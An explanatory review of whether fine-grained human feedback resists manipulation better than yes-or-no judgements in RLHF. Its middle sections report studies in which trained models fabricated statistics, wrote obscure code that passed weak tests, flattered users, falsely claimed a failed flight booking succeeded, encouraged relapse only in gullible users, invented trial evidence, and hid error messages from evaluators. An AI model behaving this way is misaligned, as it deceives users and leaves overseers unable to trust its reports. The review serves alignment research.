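# Fine-grained human feedback compared with yes-or-no correctness judgements as a training signal for language models

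## What can a person tell a model besides "right" or "wrong"?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That makes them fluent, but their answers can still be false, useless or rude. Developers therefore add a stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the kind they approve of. In the common form of RLHF, people give only a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two answers.

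When an evaluator mistakenly approves a wrong answer, training rewards the model for it. After enough of these mistakes, the model can become better at winning approval without becoming better at the task. One proposed remedy is to ask the evaluator for more than a verdict. The evaluator might mark the false sentence, name the error, grade each step, explain the fault or correct it. Feedback is fine-grained if it shows where an output is faulty, in what way, or how to fix it. Coarse feedback is a single verdict on a whole output, and its simplest form is the binary correctness judgement, "right" or "wrong".

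### From judgements to training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard three-stage procedure from a statistician's point of view. In the first stage, developers train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. The result is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model being trained.

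Next, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and annotators choose the better one from each pair. The developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer annotators would prefer. It is usually a language model too, with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that gives a single number.

In the third stage, the reward model scores the policy's answers in place of people, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from its starting version, because the reward model may be badly wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on.

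Turning choices into scores takes a formula. The common one, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. A lead of one point means that annotators should choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Only the lead enters the formula. Add ten points to both scores and every prediction stays the same, so comparisons can rank answers but cannot show whether any of them is good. Two false answers produce a winner as readily as two true ones.

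Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It uses preference pairs, meaning two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. It treats how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the starting policy as that answer's reward. DPO is simpler to run than the three-stage procedure, but it still assumes that one number per answer can sum up what people want.

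Some rewards involve no human judge. A language model can compare answers instead, or, for mathematics and programming, software can check the final result and return a one or a zero. Liu and colleagues treat these automatic checks as a complement to human feedback, since they work only where software can verify the output, and even there they cover only a small part of what makes an answer good.

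### True quality, human judgement and trained reward

An invented example will help from here on. Someone asks a chatbot for the benefits and drawbacks of planting trees along city streets, and gets five sentences:

1. Street trees shade pavements and walls, which keeps a street cooler on hot days.
2. Their leaves and roots also slow rainwater on its way to the drains.
3. A survey of 40 European cities found 62 per cent fewer road accidents on streets with trees.
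4. Many residents simply like the look of a planted street.
5. With cooler and safer streets to gain, most cities should plant more trees.

The survey in sentence 3 does not exist. The question also asked for drawbacks, but the answer doesn't mention roots that lift the pavement or the cost of watering and pruning.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. They distinguish three quantities. True quality is what developers actually want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which costs too much for routine training. The gold label is the best available record of true quality. Human judgement is what people say in practice, usually one at a time and in a hurry. The trained reward is the automatic score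 that replaces human judgement during training, and it inherits that judgement's weaknesses.

For the street-tree answer, the three can easily differ. The answer's true quality is low, but a hurried evaluator sees an exact percentage and something that looks like a source, and approves it. A reward model trained on many such approvals gives higher scores to answers with exact percentages, and a policy trained against that reward model starts to produce more of them. The reward rises, but the answers don't improve. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure.

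A gap can open between the trained reward and human judgement, or between human judgement and true quality. The first occurs when the policy finds text that the reward model overrates but any reader would reject, such as padded or repetitive answers. Liu and colleagues explain that this can happen even if the reward model was accurate on past comparisons, because training pushes the policy towards the outputs it overrates, and those comparisons may have contained few or none of them. The second occurs when people approve of something false. Wen and colleagues consider this more harmful, since people who recognise a bad output can at least discard it. Finer feedback might narrow the first gap, by giving the reward model more to learn from, without narrowing the second.

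### One answer, eight formats

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on human feedback and concludes that the pairwise comparisons common in language-model training are a very limited part of the feedback people could give. The table applies eight feedback formats to the street-tree answer, assuming a careful annotator who has noticed both faults.

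| Format | What the annotator enters | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Wrong | Which sentence is at fault, why, and how badly |
| Overall score | 2 out of 5 | Whether the lost points were for the survey, the omission or the style |
| Pairwise choice | A rival answer that mentions drawbacks is better | The reason, the margin, and whether the rival is itself correct |
| Scores on several attributes | Accuracy 2, completeness 2, clarity 5 | Which sentence is inaccurate and what is missing |
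| Marked spans | "62 per cent fewer road accidents": factual error, major | The omission, unless there is a separate label for it |
| Step-by-step grades | Sentences 1, 2 and 4 good, 3 bad, 5 doubtful | The kind of fault, and the omission |
| Written explanation | "I can't find this survey, and you left out the drawbacks" | Little, until someone has to turn it into a number |
| Direct correction | Sentence 3 deleted, a sentence on roots and upkeep added | The reasons for the changes and their relative weight |

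A yes-or-no judgement is quick to give, but it can't show that an answer is half right, a weakness that *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (2021) pointed out. A score can show this, but people use scales in very different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Annotators in the same study agreed more closely when they chose between pairs. That may not hold everywhere, since *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, cites earlier work in which choices brought no more agreement than ratings did.

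Annotators who choose between two answers don't have to rate them on a scale. However, *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) observes that the choice records neither the strength of the preference nor the reason for it. Scoring each answer on several attributes captures part of the reason. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a collection of about 256,000 model answers, includes four such scores and a written critique for each answer, all generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than human annotators.

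Step-by-step grades suit reasoning better than descriptive writing. Each line of a mathematical solution depends on the lines before it, and grading every line shows where the reasoning went wrong. Training on these grades is called process supervision, while training on the final answer alone is called outcome supervision.

A written explanation can serve the purposes of several other feedback formats. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, note that a comment can locate an error, name a violated constraint or suggest a fix. They describe comments as richer and more costly than a bare score, but less so than a full example answer. Standard reinforcement learning needs a number, however, and it is not obvious what number to give a comment that praises a good start and asks for faster code. *Language Models Can Learn from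 Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) raises this problem in criticising the usual practice of keeping the score and discarding the comment.

Corrections are easier to convert because each one contains a preference pair, in which the corrected version is better than the original. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on corrections this way, though they used simulated feedback on movement and driving tasks rather than language. For text, the conversion drops the annotator's reasons, but the two versions differ in only a few words, which narrows down what those reasons could have been.

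### Where the fault is and what kind of fault it is

Discussions of fine-grained feedback often conflate two properties: location, meaning how small a piece of text gets its own judgement, and category, meaning what sort of fault the annotator reports. If an annotator highlights sentence 3 and writes nothing, a developer knows where the fault is but cannot tell whether the claim is false or merely off the point. An accuracy score of 2 out of 5 for a five-sentence answer identifies the category, but it applies to all five sentences even when most of the error is in one.

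Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, treat how often feedback is given, which they call "density", and which kinds of error it covers as separate design choices. Their work on toxic language used a single category, toxicity, which an automatic scorer assessed after every sentence. For long answers to factual questions, they used three categories, each at its own density. Annotators judged irrelevance, repetition and incoherence by part-sentence, factual errors by sentence, and missing information across the whole answer. They couldn't highlight missing information in the answer, so they marked the sentence in the source material that the answer should have used, and said whether the gap was a missing answer, a major piece of background or a minor one.

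Annotators had to make several decisions to highlight an error. They were told to keep each span as short as possible, with one piece of information and one label. If a span was both irrelevant and false, they labelled it "irrelevant" and didn't check the fact. For a factual contradiction, they had to cite the source sentence that proved it. They then rewrote the answer with as few edits as they could.

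Two annotators who marked error spans in the same 300 examples seldom agreed on exactly where a span began and ended. They agreed far more often on whether a piece of text contained an error, matching on 83 per cent of part-sentences for irrelevance and related errors, 92 per cent of sentences for factual errors, and 85 per cent of answers for missing information. These raw percentages include some agreement by chance. Three quarters of the answers had something missing, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would match on about 62 per cent. Even so, Wu and colleagues report better agreement on each of the three categories than on pairwise choices, and attribute this to the more concrete definitions.

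In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) let annotators highlight whatever they liked or disliked and pick reasons from a list of 39. The annotators marked about five spans per answer. They agreed moderately on which of two answers was better (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this need not mean disagreement, since nobody had to mark everything and one annotator might well endorse another's highlights. That is plausible, but it also makes unmarked text ambiguous as a training signal, because an annotator may have skipped a sentence without judging it. Requiring annotators to check every sentence would remove that ambiguity.

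### How much information each format can hold

Much of the case for finer feedback rests on a count of bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If "yes" has probability p, the information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, applies this to reinforcement learning: a model that nearly always passes or nearly always fails learns almost nothing from each result. If evaluators approve nine answers in ten, a verdict carries 0.47 bits on average. At 99 in a hundred it carries 0.08. A choice between two answers has the same ceiling of one bit, however long the answers are.

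Some experimental evidence supports this count. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt, could teach a model at most 320,000 bits. In the experiment, training a small add-on of about three million adjustable numbers worked as well as training all eight billion in the model. This result is consistent with the estimate but doesn't prove it, since the task might have needed only a small adjustment anyway.

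An annotator could mark the street-tree answer on a grid with a row for each of its five sentences and a column for each of three error types: false, irrelevant and repetitive. Each of the fifteen boxes is either ticked or blank, which allows 32,768 patterns, so the grid can hold at most fifteen bits. It would hold that much only if each box were equally likely to be ticked or blank, independently of the others. Errors are rarer than that. If each box is ticked one time in ten, the maximum falls to about seven bits. The boxes are also related. The claim about "safer" streets in sentence 5 depends on sentence 3, so an annotator who rejects one will probably object to the other, and the second tick adds little information. Allowing at most one error type per sentence lowers the maximum from fifteen bits to ten, because each sentence then has only four possible states.

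Noise further reduces the information that feedback carries, even when the feedback is coarse. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. If each pair has a better report, equally likely to be either one, and experts make mistakes independently and equally often, then a single expert is right about 83 per cent of the time, and the expert's choice carries roughly a third of a bit of information about which report is better.

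A longer scale does not necessarily help. HelpSteer3, a public dataset of comparisons, records each preference on six levels from −3 to 3 with no zero, so a label can carry up to 2.6 bits instead of one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether these levels predict the choice of an annotator whose label was withheld. Strong preferences among the other annotators matched the withheld choice only 3.65 percentage points more often than weak ones did.

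Feedback that carries more information is also not necessarily more useful. The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that learning to predict text supplies far more information than a pass or fail at the end of a long attempt, yet reinforcement learning on passes and fails can improve a model noticeably within as few as ten steps. Its proposed explanation is that the little information in a pass or fail all concerns the task, while most of the information in text prediction concerns something else. By that reasoning, marking answers for repetition would do little for a model whose problem is inventing surveys, and a single verdict aimed at that problem could be more useful than the whole grid of ticks.

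The essay assumes, in a footnote, that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. This assumption is doubtful when the reward comes from human feedback. If an evaluator mistakes the accident survey for a real one and leaves the "false" box beside sentence 3 blank, training can still reward that sentence, even if the entries in the other fourteen boxes are correct.

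## How do models learn to get wrong answers approved?

A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues is the best-known evidence that training a model on people's approval can teach it to mislead them. The researchers trained small language models in three set-ups, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which. In every set-up, people approved the model's wrong answers more often after training. Other researchers have since found serious faults in part of the experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Related behaviour has appeared in commercial chatbots and in experiments on newer models.

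### Two tasks and three rewards

In one task, the model answered reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, a public collection based on passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question normally has four possible answers, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were correct. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

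The researchers used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, both small even for 2024, with about seven billion adjustable numbers each. They trained each model to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning with an automatic reward. For reading, they tried two reward models. One, trained on evaluators' verdicts from an earlier study, predicted whether people would judge an answer and its argument correct. The other predicted people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to a prompt they wrote.

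For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a reward of one to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and zero to the rest. These rewards correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

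Thirty-five experienced readers from the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python judged the results. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 students, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. The readers had three minutes per answer and could refer to the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

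### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

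Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

Before the model had any reinforcement learning, the reading evaluators were already wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two options. They had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens. After the model was trained on predicted verdicts, they did worse than guessing. The programming evaluators started further above chance but lost most of that margin.

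Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often said they were 100 per cent sure of a wrong answer. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at the 75 per cent confidence level, perhaps because the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

Evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, with no recorded drop in effort. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for most evaluators: 71 per cent with the predicted-verdict reward, 76 per cent with the Chatbot Arena reward and 90 per cent in programming. All three increases were statistically significant at the usual threshold, though the programming result, from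 only ten people, was only narrowly so (p = 0.049).

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Evaluators often found the earlier evidence irrelevant or nonsensical, but they found the later evidence convincing. One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. Before training, it supported this answer with loose general reasoning, but after training it supplied two long passages presented as quotations, with named researchers and precise sums, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. An evaluator who accepted the answer explained: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

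The statistics would not have supported the answer even if they had been genuine, because they concern national economic growth and the answer was about publishers' income. The invented accident survey in the street-tree example would work in much the same way.

In other cases the model picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to favour the wrong option. These are harder to catch than invented quotations, because an evaluator who checks the passage will find them.

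The arguments also became more consistent. In one case, the evaluator noticed that the untrained model had switched from defending option A to defending option B, whereas the trained model defended the same option throughout. The trained model's mistakes were also subtler, such as a chain of plausible statements in which the last doesn't follow from the one before. People already tended to approve assertive and long-winded answers, as earlier research had found, so a confident and orderly argument for the wrong option had a good chance of being approved.

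In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. The later programs were not always closer to correct. For one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests, while the earlier program passed 58.3 per cent but was easier to recognise as wrong.

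Evaluators approved the trained model's wrong programs partly because the code was harder to read. These programs had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named pieces, and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple ones. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

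None of this requires an intention to deceive, since a program that handled only simple inputs earned the same reward as a correct one. The lack of intention may also make flawed programs harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

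### A yes or no that was always right

The researchers also trained models on the gold labels to find out whether the imperfect rewards were responsible. A reading answer earned a reward of one if it was correct and zero if it was wrong, regardless of the argument it gave. A program had to pass all its tests. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

This time correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the model's arguments stayed unconvincing because it wasn't rewarded for improving them, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

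The result suggests that errors in the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. It also complicates the case for fine-grained feedback, because the reward in this control was a single yes or no, and it did little harm when it was correct. To help, finer feedback has to make evaluators' mistakes rarer or make each mistake less damaging to training.

The study can't show whether it would do either, because Wen and colleagues never varied the format. Evaluators chose one of five confidence levels, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as approval, so an unsure evaluator counted as rejecting the answer. The researchers used these judgements only to measure the finished models. The training rewards came from predicted verdicts, predicted choices between answers, and two simple tests, all of which scored an output as a whole.

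The evaluation form also had a box for a written reason, where the evaluator made the remark about statistics. Writing a reason did not stop that evaluator from accepting the answer. It may have helped others, but there was no comparison group without the box.

Wen and colleagues list as one limitation of their work that they asked only for a judgement of correct or incorrect. They suggest studying whether other kinds of feedback, such as the fine-grained feedback of Wu and colleagues, would be more robust. The hypothesis that finer feedback would resist this kind of manipulation comes from that suggestion and has no experimental support.

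### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, the reward models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

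The model in training had little more information, because the code cut each passage from thousands of tokens to the first few hundred. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model with so little information can do little except guess and make the guess convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

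They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70 per cent during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near chance.

A further run kept the new model and prompt but left the text out again. Accuracy returned to near chance, but the run did not meet Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while reward rises. This suggests that the older model or its prompt contributed to the original effect, which they attribute entirely to the missing text. Their definition is also stricter than the usual one, which includes cases where reward rises and accuracy stays flat.

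When Chandna and colleagues raised these problems, the original researchers replied that the omission was deliberate, since hurried evaluators can't check a long passage either. This is partly right, but a hurried reader can at least look up one suspicious sentence, and the reward model could not. The original paper also never mentions the missing text and presents the procedure as standard RLHF.

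The rerun included no human evaluators and didn't cover the predicted-verdict reward or the programming task. In the programming task, the code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs. These faults are milder, so the programming result is the more reliable of the two, though it is based on ten students.

People who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the training than before it, and those judgements are not in question. It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF, with a better-informed reward model, would produce such answers at a similar rate. The missing passage also matters for fine-grained feedback, because a judge without it can't tell which sentence of an argument is false, however detailed the feedback form is.

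### Thumbs, hearts and flattery

Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in commercial systems. Their criticism concerns paid annotators, not chatbot users who press a feedback button with less time and no instructions.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. Sycophancy is the usual word for telling people what they want to hear.

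The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data, so the thumbs reward was likely one of several causes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

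User approval also helped the update through its final checks. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. If people reward flattery both in training and in the trial before launch, the trial will not catch the problem.

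Meta ran a more controlled test on users of its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user would put a heart on a message, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

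The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the version with none, and a version with an intermediate weight received 9.7 per cent more. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on those. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often send a heart as they leave a conversation. A heart records that someone liked a message, so these results show that the model learned to please users but don't establish that it learned to state falsehoods.

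### Lying about a booking

False statements are easier to study with simulated users, because the researchers control what each user knows. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment.) Their training method learns from single answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers.

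In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, it told them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it ignored the error and continued the conversation.

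In another scenario, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful temptation, such as going back to drugs. Williams and colleagues divided the users into a gullible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a sensible majority, who didn't. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged the harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change in that model.

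Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenario, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including a plain yes-or-no judgement, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and none was clearly best. All of them judged a conversation as a whole, so the comparison doesn't directly test the marking of individual faults. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. This suggests that feedback aimed at one kind of misconduct can fail to prevent a less obvious kind.

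Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users. A chatbot can learn a lot about a user from the conversation, but it usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only use tactics that work on annotators in general.

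### Newer models and harder audiences

Later experiments found similar patterns with other models and other measures. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of answers given the top rating of five rose to more than 80 per cent after RLHF. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. On political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8 per cent and unverified claims by 4.2 per cent.

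Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested what happens when persuasion is almost the whole reward. They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another model could check the prosecutor's claims against the list and count those that were invented. A language model acting as the juror gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the overall rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

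The smaller model raised a sceptical juror's probability estimate, which started at 10 per cent, by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so honest methods could work too, but the reward did not distinguish honest arguments from invented facts. The models also invented more claims in two settings outside their training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

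The model used false information in 73 per cent of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against a sceptical one. The juror was a language model, and a person might have believed less. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on simply telling evaluators to be harder to convince, because that does not help them check whether a claim is true.

The models may have invented some claims by mistake. Wei and colleagues showed the models evidence alongside claims the models had invented, and asked whether the claims were true. The models became worse at recognising their inventions as training went on. However, training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make their arguments more honest. The best balance between honesty and persuasiveness came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics with a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading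 tactics. The penalty requires a judge that can recognise invented claims, which is much easier when every case comes with a complete list of the evidence.

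## Why might finer feedback be harder to manipulate?

Unlike the judge in the Old Bailey experiment, people who evaluate a chatbot's answers seldom have a complete list of the evidence, so finer feedback would have to protect them in some other way.

There are four arguments that finer feedback could be harder to manipulate. Annotators who must mark errors will check claims that they would otherwise skim. If the penalty falls on the faulty passage itself, a model can't make up for the fault with good writing elsewhere. Separate rewards for separate faults limit how much reward a model can get from any one trick. Written reasons let developers find out why annotators approved an answer. Each argument depends on conditions that a persuasive model can break. The relevant research is mostly mathematical, or uses simulated feedback and automatic checkers instead of people.

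### Checking sentences that a reader would skim

An annotator who has to label every sentence must at least look at any that cites an invented survey, while an evaluator who only has to say yes or no can stop reading as soon as the answer seems sound.

A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. An answer has eight sentences, one of them false, and the evaluator approves it unless they catch the falsehood. If they check a share c of the sentences, picked at random, and catch a falsehood in a checked sentence with probability d, then

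P(approval) = 1 − c × d

| What the evaluator does | Share checked (c) | Chance of catching the falsehood (d) | Chance of approving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks two sentences | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| Checks all eight with the same care | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Checks all eight in the time for two | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Checks all eight, but the sentence looks fine on its own | 100% | 5% | 95% |

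Checking every sentence carefully lowers approval from 80 to 20 per cent, but it takes four times as long. If the evaluator has to fit eight checks into the time for two, most of the benefit disappears. If the chance of catching the falsehood drops below 20 per cent, checking two sentences properly would be better.

The 95 per cent figure can be fairly compared with skimming only if the falsehood is equally well hidden in both cases. An evaluator who checked only two sentences for this falsehood would approve the answer almost 99 per cent of the time, so both methods usually miss it. The wrong arguments built on real quotations in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues were of this sort.

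The formula also leaves out false alarms. If an annotator wrongly flags 5 per cent of true sentences, a correct answer of eight sentences has a 34 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with about 10 per cent if the annotator checks only two of the sentences. Developers could reject only answers with at least two flags, but then answers with a single false sentence would get through.

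Marking errors should therefore help when annotators have enough time and can find the errors by reading the sentence closely. The argument also assumes that annotators check more claims when they have to mark errors, which only experiments on people can establish.

### Penalising a fault where it occurs

Suppose an evaluator doubts the sentence about the accident survey but approves the street-tree answer because the other four sentences read well. Training then makes all five sentences more likely. With a separate reward for each sentence, training can discourage the survey sentence and keep the rest. If a good sentence earns one point and a false one loses two, the answer scores 2 with the survey sentence and 4 without it. Better writing in the other sentences would raise both totals equally, so dropping the survey sentence would still improve the score.

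This works only if the penalty for the false sentence is larger than what that sentence adds to scores elsewhere in the answer. If the invented survey in sentence 3 led an annotator to score sentence 5, which relies on it, three points higher, the model could still gain by inventing it. The annotator also has to judge sentence 3 separately from the writing around it, which may be difficult when the whole answer sounds confident.

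Corrections isolate a fault in another way. CH-Wang and colleagues have the model rewrite the passages an annotator disliked, one at a time from left to right, and each version forms a preference pair with the next. Since the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, the text that both versions share should have little influence on the result, and the reward model has to attribute the preference to the passage that changed. If the two answers were written separately, the annotator might have preferred one for its tone.

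A theoretical result seems to point the other way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited, error-free comparisons narrow down the reward a teacher has in mind more than unlimited corrections do. A correction is itself a comparison between an original course of action and an improved one with the same starting point, so a teacher who can compare any two courses of action can make all of those comparisons and others.

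The proof has limited relevance to language models. The extra comparisons are between courses of action with different starting points, whereas annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. The proof also assumes that the teacher knows the true reward and never makes mistakes, so it doesn't cover a teacher whom the model has misled.

The simulations in the same paper are more favourable to local feedback. In a grid with patches of lava, a learner that received stop signals did better than one that received comparisons between randomly chosen routes. The stop signals were more useful because they came mostly when the agent was about to enter the lava, by far the worst mistake, while two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched it.

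### Omissions and misleading impressions

The street-tree answer never mentions the drawbacks of planting, and that omission isn't in any one sentence. The annotator has to know what is missing, unless they have a source text like the one Wu and colleagues gave their annotators. An answer can also mislead through its choice of true statements, and an annotator who marks sentences one by one could pass every sentence.

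Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied a more general form of this problem, in which evaluators see only part of what a model did. In their main example, an evaluator reads the log of an assistant installing software, and the assistant can use a command that hides error messages. If a package is missing from the log, either the assistant never tried to install it or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. An evaluator who thinks the assistant is unlikely to hide errors will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training on that preference teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

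Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy scores better by making evaluators overestimate its results. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a policy does worse work to avoid being underestimated. For example, an assistant might print a long log to prove that an installation succeeded, even though the evaluator would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues proved that a policy trained on a partial view must show at least one of these faults if it isn't truly the best policy and the best policy doesn't look best to the evaluator. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

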